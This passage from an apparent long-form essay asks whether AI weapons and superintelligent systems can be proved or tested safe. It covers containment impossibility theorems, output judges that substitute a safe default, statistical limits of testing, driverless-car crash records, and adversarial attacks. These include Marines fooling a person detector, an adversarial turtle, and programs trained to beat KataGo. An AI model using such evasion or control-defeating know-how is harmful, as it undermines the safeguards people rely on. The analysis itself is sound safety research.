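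The assumption about simulation is also too weak to support the argument's conclusion. Suppose that a drone has the signature-checked release circuit described earlier, and that its flight computer can run any program but cannot forge a signature. Engineers could prove "no release without a signature" by examining the circuit alone, without predicting anything about the flight computer. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* contains a similar leap, from the theorems of Gödel and Turing to the claim that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. The flight computer may well be unpredictable in some respects without making the release circuit unpredictable.

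Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of programs, but they think this doesn't help with a superintelligence, because a machine meant to solve problems such as epidemics and climate change needs an unrestricted programming language and powerful sensors. They allow that approximate checks could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. They also note that people run billions of unproven programs on their phones every day without disaster, but doubt that the same would hold for a superintelligence.

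In the preprint *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can make advanced AI safer but never completely safe, and that this is not enough when a single failure could end humanity. He complains that nobody has published a proof that the control problem is solvable, although computer scientists normally check this before spending money on a problem. The complaint is fair, but the lack of such a proof does not show that the problem is unsolvable.

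Yampolskiy focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that controlled it would also control simpler systems. But simpler systems may be controllable even if a superintelligence is not. Yampolskiy himself says that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is verifiable and "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". A drone's fence controller is probably closer to the tic-tac-toe program than to the superintelligence. He also quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample is enough to refute it.

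### Newer theorems

More recent work applies the same ideas to commercial AI agents, which write small programs and submit them to be run. In the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks whether a gatekeeper could correctly sort these programs into safe and unsafe by reading their code. He assumes that the programming language can express any computation, that time and memory are unlimited, that the rules concern visible behaviour, and that every verdict must come with finite evidence a machine can check.

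Under these assumptions, no pair of rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs, can be both correct and complete. For a prohibition such as "never release a weapon", a gatekeeper can catch every violation by running the program and waiting, since the release must happen at some definite step. But no finite record can show that a release will never happen, so some safe programs will always lack evidence that they are safe. For a duty such as "answer every request eventually", neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed.

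Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook does not permit. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it, and releases the weapon if it finds any. A rulebook that permits only safe programs cannot permit this one, because the search would then succeed and the program would release the weapon. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe because it never releases the weapon.

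A time limit makes the problem solvable. If every program must stop after *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run a program for *T* steps in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the system, and see what it does. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. If one were, a program could run the checker on its own code and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted, which would make the prediction wrong.

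Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs in a simple language, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A test of 32 steps missed 0.2%, and a test of 128 missed none. But a version of the Goldbach program that takes the forbidden action if it finds a counterexample passed every test up to a million steps, and nobody knows whether it is safe. He warns that results from random programs don't show how often real agents would cause trouble.

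Another preprint, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), makes a claim about single decisions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because the program would more or less have to contain them.

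Hasan represents each decision as a string *x* that records the AI's input, its output and the policy it must follow. He assumes that strings that comply with the policy are plentiful, and that the verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. He proves that, once *n* is large enough, the theory cannot prove for any particular *x* that *x* both complies with the policy and has complexity above *n*.

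To see why, suppose the theory could prove such a statement for *n* equal to one million bits. A program could then search the theory's proofs for a statement of this kind and print the *x* it mentions. The program would need only a fixed set of instructions plus the number *n*, which takes 20 bits to write. If the instructions took a few thousand bits, the program would be far shorter than a million bits. Because it prints *x*, the complexity of *x* would also be far below a million bits, which contradicts the proved statement.

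The theorem looks correct, but it does not support Hasan's main conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal theory cannot prove statements of the form "the complexity of *x* is above *n*" once *n* is large enough. A verifier therefore cannot prove that a decision is both compliant and above that complexity, whatever the policy requires, but it only needs to prove that the decision is compliant.

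For example, suppose the policy is to hold fire, and a record contains a camera image several million bits long followed by the output "hold fire". A verifier can certify this record, and every compliant record of this kind, by reading the last two words, however complex the image. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision as an alternative to a universal verifier, but the verifier in his theorem already checks proofs about individual decisions. Proofs can be attached to all compliant decisions only if all those proofs exist, in which case his conclusion is false.

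### When "safe" means "accurate"

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), also a preprint, proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. The result is less alarming than it sounds because the paper defines these words in unusual ways. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

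The simplest version of the proof concerns an AI system *A* that judges whether programs always stop. A program *G* runs *A* on *G*'s own text. If *A* outputs that *G* always stops, *G* loops forever, and otherwise *G* stops. A safe *A* can never output that *G* always stops, because that output would make itself false, so *G* does stop. Anyone who trusts *A* can prove this, but *A* cannot give that answer. Since a person can solve a problem that *A* cannot, *A* is not an AGI.

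The reasoning is valid, but it has little to do with harm. By this definition, an AI that truthfully announced it would bomb a hospital, and then did so, would be safe, while one that once got a sum wrong would be unsafe even if the mistake hurt nobody. Pérez-Acle describes the same property as "accurate", which is a better word for it.

The theorem also doesn't prevent a system from being both safe and trusted. It only means that such a system has to answer "don't know" about certain contrived programs that people can settle, which would hardly matter for a weapon. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that real deployments may rely on more practical definitions of safety. They also prove a version of the theorem that tolerates some error. An AI that always finishes, and whose stated probabilities are never off by more than 0.25, must still abstain on some program that can be proven to stop with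 a probability of at least 99%.

The comparison between people and machines is also less one-sided than it sounds. Someone could write a program that loops forever if a particular mathematician declares that it will stop, and stops otherwise. She could never correctly declare that it stops, but her colleagues could see that it does if she stays silent. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to show that people reason better than AI in general.

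### Why the general conclusion fails

"No checker works for every program" means that for each checker there is some program it cannot judge correctly. It does not follow that no AI can be proved safe. The ACAS Xu networks, for instance, have proven properties, even though no tool can check arbitrary programs for the same properties.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes this point by analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers choose which programs to build, and they can choose ones whose structure makes a proof possible. The containment paper assumes that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, but CSER replies that its designers could build it not to.

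Designers can also use a checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove safe. The eBPF verifier does this for small programs before they run inside the core of an operating system. A drone could reject any software update unless it could confirm that every path to the release instruction goes through the signature check. It would reject the Goldbach program, which may be safe, but that rejection would not hurt anyone.

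This also answers the point that the error rate can never reach zero. A checker can err by approving harmful programs or by refusing harmless ones, and a cautious checker can avoid the first kind of error entirely. The theorems guarantee only that it will refuse some safe programs.

How many programs a checker refuses depends on the checker and on the programs. Pérez-Acle tested 483,641 very short programs. Methods that gave a verdict only on conclusive evidence determined whether 98.2% of them were safe, without a mistake. A cruder test did much worse. It rejected any tiny machine whose description contained the forbidden action, even if the machine could never reach that action. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. Programmers could do better than these figures suggest, because they can learn what a checker accepts and write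 programs to suit it.

### Systems built to halt

Another way to avoid the halting problem is to build only systems that are certain to stop. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, a peer-reviewed paper by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), begins with ordinary neural networks. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, for each input, so it always finishes. If its input is always *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and a computer could in principle run the network on each of them and check every output against a rule. This procedure is guaranteed to determine whether the network ever breaks the rule.

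Melo and colleagues also propose an easier method: checking each output as it appears. A second program, which they call a judge, checks whether the output follows the rule. If it doesn't, the system replaces it with a default that passes this check. On a drone, the default could be to hold fire. The combined system then provably follows the rule on every input, without anyone having to understand the network. This works only if the judge is accurate, and nobody knows how to write a reliable judge for a rule like "do not attack civilians".

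Running a model in a loop can remove the guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece and could in theory go on forever, so developers stop it after a set number of steps. But an agent usually runs the model repeatedly, feeding each result into the next step, and this larger loop may never end even though each run of the model does. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole system, or a design that forces it into a final state it cannot leave.

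A system can halt and still be unsafe, as when a drone bombs a hospital and then switches itself off. Engineers can also prove things about a system that never halts. For example, they could prove that a fence controller running in an endless loop keeps the drone inside the fence by showing that each step leaves enough room to brake. If a system is guaranteed to halt and its inputs have a fixed size, a computer could determine whether it is safe, given enough time.

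### Too large to check

Checking every possible input may take more time than anyone has. If a network's input is only 100 bits long, a computer testing a trillion inputs per second would need about 40 billion years to try them all. A black-and-white camera image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, contains about 2.5 million bits, and the number of possible images has roughly 740,000 digits. Melo and colleagues accept that their exhaustive check is "intractable" and want designers to keep systems small enough for a check to be practical.

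A faster computer would not remove the difficulty. A real computer has limited memory, so a procedure could in principle settle any question about its behaviour. But *m* bits of memory allow 2^*m* states, and Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right about such machines must take on the order of 2^*m* steps on some of them. It must also have more memory than the programs it judges, apart from a fixed allowance. If an AI filled the world's largest data centre, a checker that was right about every possible program of that size would need a larger one.

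These are again worst cases, and a proof does not always have to check the possibilities one at a time. The braking calculation for the fence covers infinitely many positions in a few lines, and the ACAS Xu prover handled whole ranges of angles and speeds at once. Melo and colleagues mention a way to divide a network's inputs into regions where it behaves linearly and check those regions instead. A huge number of inputs therefore does not rule out a proof, but the proof has to use some regularity in the system, and a large network trained on examples may not have a convenient one. CSER concedes that complex AI may remain unpredictable in practice even though no theorem rules out predicting it.

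The more serious worry is that people may not be able to verify the AI systems they most want. In 2021, CSER suggested that designers could keep an AI from running arbitrary programs. That restriction would sacrifice more now than it seemed to then, since today's agents are useful partly because they write and run code that their designers have never seen. A checker could still examine each piece of code and refuse anything it could not prove safe, but it might refuse so much that users would switch it off. The theorems do not establish how much usefulness would be lost, and the experiments with toy programs are too small to show it.

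Most of the weapons discussed so far do not need this kind of generality. A homing drone can run a fixed program for a 20-minute flight, and its release circuit can be simple enough to verify completely, so the halting problem is hardly an obstacle. It matters more for a language model that plans attacks by writing and running its own software, because that system is much closer to the machine Alfonseca and colleagues considered.

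## What testing can show, and what an enemy changes

Engineers cannot prove that a drone will recognise a tank, so they have to run trials and count how often it mistakes something else for one. Trials can show that a weapon is fairly reliable, but showing that it is extremely reliable takes far more trials than anyone can run. An enemy can also make a good result misleading.

### Three divided by the number of tests

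Suppose a weapon has the same unknown probability *p* of attacking the wrong thing in every engagement, and no engagement affects another. The probability that *n* test engagements all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long clean run is unlikely if *p* is large, so it counts as evidence against large values of *p*. Statisticians usually look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

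(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of series of *n* tests would include at least one failure.

After 300 engagements without a mistake, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. After 3,000 it is 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower than the limit, but the tests alone cannot show that it is.

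An error rate of 1% means an average of 100 wrong targets over 10,000 attacks, though it may sound tolerable for a single attack. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that average could still be as high as ten. A commander needs 30,000 tests without a failure as evidence that 10,000 attacks will produce at most one mistake on average. If one test fails, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the engineers then change the software to fix the fault, they have a new, untested system.

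Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the same rule, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this target. That would take one machine running day and night about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines about 340 years.

### Why very low failure rates are so hard to prove

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. The expected wait for a single failure would be 1.14 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000, and they thought test budgets would rarely cover more than ten units.

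They also looked for shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In a program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the last of those faults would appear so rarely that testers would need some 340,000 years to find it. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

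Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This multiplies reliability only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli found no adequate basis for assuming they do. There is probably even less reason to assume independence for two image recognisers trained on the same photographs.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two computer scientists in London, reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route. Suppose an observer starts out considering every failure rate equally plausible for a system, then watches it run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is then *t*/(*t* + *s*), so it has only an even chance of lasting as long again. If a drone has completed 300 engagements without a mistake, such an observer should give it about a 3%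 chance of completing the next 10,000 without one.

People testing a machine usually know more about it than this. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. That earlier confidence matters a great deal. Suppose that a drone's error rate is either one in 10,000 or one in 100, and that it has just passed 300 tests. An engineer who was 90% sure of the lower rate beforehand should now be 99% sure. A sceptic who saw the same tests but began only 10% sure should now be 69% sure, which is a large shift but still leaves the two in disagreement.

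Extremely reliable software can still exist. Airliners depend on software that has rarely caused a disaster, even though no tester could have established its failure rate before the first passenger flight. Engineers relied on careful design and analysis, and decades of service later provided the data to estimate that rate.

Measurement is still possible in some cases. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and can be tested quickly. At one input per day in use and a tenth of a second per test, testing to their target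 would take about 16 months instead of a million years.

A drone that makes one decision to attack per flight looks rather like such a system. If a simulator can run one decision in a tenth of a second, a thousand computers could run 3 billion in about three and a half days, so a shortage of trials is not always the obstacle. But the 3/*n* limit would then apply to the simulated world, and someone would still have to find out how closely that world resembles the real one.

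### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars offer the best evidence so far of how a learning system performs when it controls something dangerous for a very long time. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, by the 3/*n* rule. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving at 25 miles per hour around the clock. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

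Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would support the equivalent claim about injuries. Frequent harms are generally easy to measure through testing, while the rarest and worst take longest. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe simply by driving them before release.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020) disputes the need for billions of miles. Young calculated that fleets in the United States and China need only millions to meet a strict target for fatal crashes, while Sweden needs 1.9 billion because its human drivers already have so few fatal crashes. This may conflict less with the RAND study than it seems, since that study's figure of 275 million is also in the millions. Its billions are mostly for measuring a rate precisely, which is harder than showing that the rate is below a limit.

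By June 2026 Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable roads. That is about three such crashes instead of 58. With three crashes in *n* miles, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 7.75/*n*, which here is one serious crash per 35 million miles. The human rate is about one per 5 million, roughly seven times that upper limit.

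These are Waymo's own figures, though it publishes the data behind them, and they exclude motorways and places with much snow. Waymo says it still has too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths alone. So the largest driverless record in America is strong evidence about serious crashes taken together, but it doesn't settle the question the RAND study started with.

An independent study supports the general picture. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found 68% fewer than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the cars did slightly worse than people, though on a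 small sample. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because the others do not publish their mileage.

### Why weapons cannot collect such evidence

An army fires few of its expensive weapons in peacetime, and it can't reuse a munition that explodes in a test. If each munition cost $100,000, 3,000 live tests would cost $300 million, and the results would strictly apply to only one version of the software. Waymo has a milder form of this problem. Its cars drive every day, but it still pools miles from many software releases because each release alone would have too little data.

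Cheap drones weaken this argument, since both armies in Ukraine use them in enormous numbers. If even a small share selected their own targets, they would soon pass 3,000 engagements. But those engagements count as evidence only if someone records whether each target was the right one. A car crash leaves a damaged vehicle and often a police report, and American law requires companies to report such crashes. A drone's camera stops working on impact, often behind enemy lines, and its crew may count a burning truck as a success without learning who was driving it. Unnoticed failures make the weapon appear more reliable than it is.

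Conditions also vary more on a battlefield than on city streets. A robotaxi passes the same junction thousands of times, while a weapon may meet a particular mix of weather, terrain and enemy equipment only once. Testers can get plenty of images from recorded footage without firing anything, but 10,000 frames of one tank on one afternoon are much closer to one trial than to 10,000.

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, therefore uses data on self-driving cars in place of the missing military data. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she divides California's 2023 self-driving car crashes into four types. The last column below adds a possible equivalent for a weapon.

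| Type of crash | Share | Foreseen in design? | Possible equivalent in a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable false detection: the car brakes for nothing and another car hits it from behind | 50% | No | It attacks a "tank" that is really a shadow or a barn |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | No | A civilian runs into the target area |
| Missed detection | 10% | Yes | It fails to notice people beside the target |
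| Planning mistake | 7% | Yes | It recognises the target but attacks from a dangerous direction |

The designers had foreseen only the two rarer types. The types behind five crashes in six were discovered only after the cars were on the road. Cummings infers that weapons with similar technology will also have hidden faults, and that armies that test only in simulation may never find them. She wants governments to share the cost of physical test ranges and agree on detailed test protocols. She considers a ban on AI in weapons impractical because the same technology runs household devices.

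Her main example is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her. She ended up underneath the car, where its sensors couldn't detect her, so it pulled over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the cautious thing to do after a crash. For a weapon, the cautious default is usually to hold fire or break off, but this could also cause harm in a situation nobody had imagined, for example if a drone carrying explosives aborted its attack and came down in a playground.

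Parts of the comparison are weaker because the 50% figure is a share of crashes, which can rise when other kinds of crash become rare. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are also front-to-rear collisions, but Waymo has 48% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. Cummings also rejects generative AI for weapons partly because of tests with GPT-4 and older models, and her statement that such models cannot reliably do mathematics is now out of date. The lesson about faults that appear only in use does not depend on either point.

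She also objects that there is no such thing as a self-driving car, because every company has staff who help the vehicles remotely. Waymo replies that its cars are autonomous by industry standards and that an outside audit has reviewed its remote assistance. The label hardly matters for road safety, since the crash figures are good either way, but it matters a lot for weapons. The figures describe cars that can get help from a person in situations they can't handle, and a drone whose radio link is jammed can't get that help.

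### Places and seasons the testers did not see

The 3/*n* rule assumes that testers and users meet the same mix of circumstances. Suppose a drone makes one error in 10,000 engagements on clear ground and one in 20 in snow. If 1% of the tests are in snow, the overall error rate is about 0.06%, and the drone may well pass. If the army then uses the same drone in a war where half the engagements are in snow, the error rate rises to 2.5%, about 40 times as high.

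Even small differences between the original test data and new data can lower a program's accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley assembled a new set of test photographs for ImageNet, the best-known image recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs they tried scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones, although both sets came from the internet and nobody had tried to make the new one difficult.

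Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe how weapons could have the same problem. In their simplest hypothetical case, a targeting program that learned in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In a subtler case, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. The adjustments may make it worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical images. Users might not notice, because a learned program gives few signs of why it chose a target.

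Testing a weapon wherever it might fight helps, but nobody can hold a peacetime exercise in an enemy's capital. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments might even seek out conflicts in which to test such weapons. A monitor that makes the weapon hold fire in unfamiliar surroundings would need the same kind of testing, because it would have to detect things its designers had not seen.

### An enemy who looks for the failure

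Tests measure how often a weapon fails under conditions that arise by chance, such as snow. An enemy will look for conditions that confuse a drone and create them as often as possible, so test results then lose most of their value as predictions.

Suppose a recogniser fails on one scene in a million. If scenes turn up at random, 10,000 attacks will probably all take place without a failure. But if the enemy finds a scene that causes a failure and can reproduce it, perhaps with a pattern of paint, every attack may fail. The assumptions that *p* is constant and that engagements are independent then no longer hold. All the drones run the same software, so what fools one will probably fool the rest. Soldiers also make mistakes, but a trick that works on one sentry may not work on the next.

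Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a small test of this kind in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days adjusting a system meant to detect people while a squad of US Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day the Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one dressed as a fir tree. None of them needed to know anything about machine learning, and a human guard would probably have noticed the two under the box.

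More technical attacks can be much harder for people to notice. In 2018 researchers at MIT showed a 3D-printed toy turtle whose surface pattern led a standard image recogniser to label it a rifle from most angles, though to a person it was plainly a turtle. This adversarial object matters for weapons because the effect survived changes of viewpoint.

Driverless cars have had few determined opponents, although protesters in San Francisco found in 2023 that they could immobilise one by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. A stopped car is mostly a nuisance. Cummings treats unpredictable outputs as one of the main dangers of AI in weapons, and for ordinary safety engineering that seems right. But an enemy can exploit perfect predictability, because if a program always gives the same output for the same input, a trick that works once will work every time.

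An enemy will usually want to hide its tanks rather than get civilians killed, so many attacks of this kind would make a weapon useless without making it more dangerous. But if the software starts mistaking tanks for buses, the army may tell its developers to loosen the target profile until the weapon recognizes the tanks again, and it may then attack real buses. An enemy could also try to turn a weapon against the troops who launched it, or provoke a massacre for propaganda.

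Armies can hire people to attack their own systems, as DARPA did with its helicopter, and this finds faults that random tests would miss. But if hired attackers fail 300 times, the 3/*n* rule can't be used to conclude that the failure rate is at most 1%, because their attempts are not a random sample of what the enemy will try. A more skilled team might succeed within hours.

### Guarantees against small changes

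As with the collision-avoidance networks, a proof can cover inputs that no tester has tried, including ones that an enemy would choose. For images, researchers use a narrower guarantee called certified robustness. A recogniser is certifiably robust at an image *x* with radius *R* if a proof shows that it gives every image within distance *R* of *x* the same label as *x*. The distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers that make up the image.

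The most widely used method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, labels them all, and outputs the most common label. A small change to the original image can shift the votes only slightly, so a label with a large majority is safe from small changes. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning label has a probability of at least *p* on a noisy copy, with *p* above one half, the guaranteed radius is

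*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The system has to estimate *p* from samples, and the 3/*n* rule applies here because a computer draws the noise and can make the samples independent. Suppose the system has already chosen the label "bus", then labels 300 new noisy copies, all as "bus". With 95% confidence, the probability of any other label is at most 1%, so *p* is at least 0.99. If *σ* is 0.5 on a scale where each number in the image runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

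This is a very small distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Changing all of them by 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, gives a distance of 1.16. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of about 1.73, which is already outside the guarantee. A tarpaulin or a strip of tape on the roof of a vehicle would be far outside it. The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, so a system that has labelled a bus as a tank may be certified as robust even though the label is wrong.

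Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system labels correctly with a guarantee that no change within a chosen radius will alter the label. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. The other 29% of images had either a wrong label or no guarantee at that radius.

Other researchers attack a system with the best methods they know and count how many images it still labels correctly. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change every number in an image by up to 3% of its range. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy under a standard set of attacks in 2024, compared with about 94% on unaltered images, and a later refinement raised the 74% to about 75%. For changes of the same size, certified accuracy was only about 40% in one of the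 better results, from 2022. Those figures come from different networks. For any one network, the true accuracy against a perfect attacker lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under known attacks.

The higher figure deserves some suspicion, because defences have often failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had recently accepted. Seven relied on an effect that made attacks look harder than they were. The researchers completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh.

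### How strong Go programs lost

The board game Go is a good test of whether a sufficiently capable system would still have such weaknesses, because the best programs have been far stronger than any human player for years. They also learn by playing against themselves, so they have practiced against a skilled opponent, and they always have a clear view of the board.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. In results from 2023, their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it, but it won by steering the game towards positions in which KataGo made blunders that a decent human player would avoid. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against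 a KataGo bot.

KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself without getting rid of this flaw. It was superb by any average measure, and a tester who sampled its ordinary games would have had no reason to doubt it, because the positions that defeated it almost never came up until someone deliberately tried to create them.

In 2024, many of the same researchers tested three defences. The developers of KataGo had added examples of the losing positions to its training, but a newly trained attacker still won 91% of its games. The researchers trained another version through repeated rounds in which attacker and defender learned from each other. It resisted the attackers it had already faced, but a new one beat it 81% of the time. They also built a Go program around a different type of neural network, and an attacker won 78% of games against it. The defences made attacks more difficult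 in some respects, but none withstood an attacker that could train against the finished program.

The attackers in these experiments could play against KataGo as often as they liked, but an enemy at war may not be able to practise against a weapon in this way. Their program also won only a few per cent of games when they tried it unchanged on other strong Go programs. So secrecy and variety offer some protection, and an army that fields several different recognisers may be harder to defeat with one trick. But a weapon that flies into enemy territory is hard to keep secret, because some of the drones will land there without exploding. Once the enemy has recovered a working copy, its engineers can practise against it in private.

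## Whether sustained research can remove the remaining risk

KataGo lost to new attackers after each of three attempts to defend it, but three attempts are not many. Nobody could have proved in 1930 that flying would become one of the safest ways to travel. Engineers and investigators made it so over decades by working out why aircraft crashed and fixing the causes. Many people expect research to do the same for AI.

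### An argument from steady progress

Their case is an inductive argument, meaning that it projects a past pattern into the future. It has three premises.

1. Researchers can find the ways in which a system fails.
2. Their fixes last.
3. The system changes slowly enough for fixes to accumulate.

The conclusion is that enough research will bring the risk as low as anyone likes.

A risk that halves every ten years falls to about a thousandth of its starting level within a century. It will eventually drop below any limit a regulator sets, but it never reaches zero. The argument can therefore support a claim that a system is safe enough, but not that it is entirely safe. The number of accidents also depends on how much people use the system. If flights double every decade while the risk per flight halves, the number of crashes stays the same.

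In a simple model, the number of faults that remain in the long run depends heavily on how fast the system changes. Suppose a system has *N* faults at the start of a year, engineers remove a share *f* of them during the year, and changes to the system add *a* more. The next year starts with (1 − *f*)*N* + *a* faults, and over time the number settles at *a*/*f*. If engineers remove half the faults each year and changes add 20, the system ends up with 40 faults, whether it began with 30 or 3,000. Removing 80% a year lowers this only to 25. If the design stops changing, *a* is zero and the number of faults falls towards zero. The model overstates what research can achieve, because it treats all faults as equally easy to find.

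### What made flying safer

Commercial aviation is the best example of the argument working. The Aviation Safety Network counted about six fatal airliner accidents per million flights in 1970 and about 0.5 per million in 2019. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly halving every decade.

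The number of fatal airline accidents varies a lot from year to year. The airline association IATA counted one in 37 million flights in 2023 and seven in 40.6 million in 2024, or about 0.17 per million. In 2025, two crashes alone, in Washington and Ahmedabad, killed 327 people. A century of effort has made the risk very low but has not removed it.

Aviation satisfied the premises unusually well. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, as they have with the Boeing 737, which first flew in 1967, so a correction still protects passengers many years later. International rules require states to investigate serious crashes in order to prevent more of them, not to assign blame, and recorders built to survive the impact show investigators what happened. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and controllers since 1976. When investigators find a dangerous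 fault, regulators can order every operator of that type to repair it.

However, long experience with a system does not protect against failures in new parts. Boeing had half a century of experience with the 737 when it gave the 737 MAX new software that could push the nose down on the reading of a single sensor, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Safety fixes can also introduce risks. After the September 2001 attacks, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out behind such a door and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The door worked as intended, so even a fix that lasts can create a new way to fail.

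### How far AI resembles aviation

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, change much faster than airliners. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were also out by mid-November. Developers can reuse their training methods and tests for each new model, but they have to check again whether old fixes still work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If that happened, experience with earlier models would be a poor guide.

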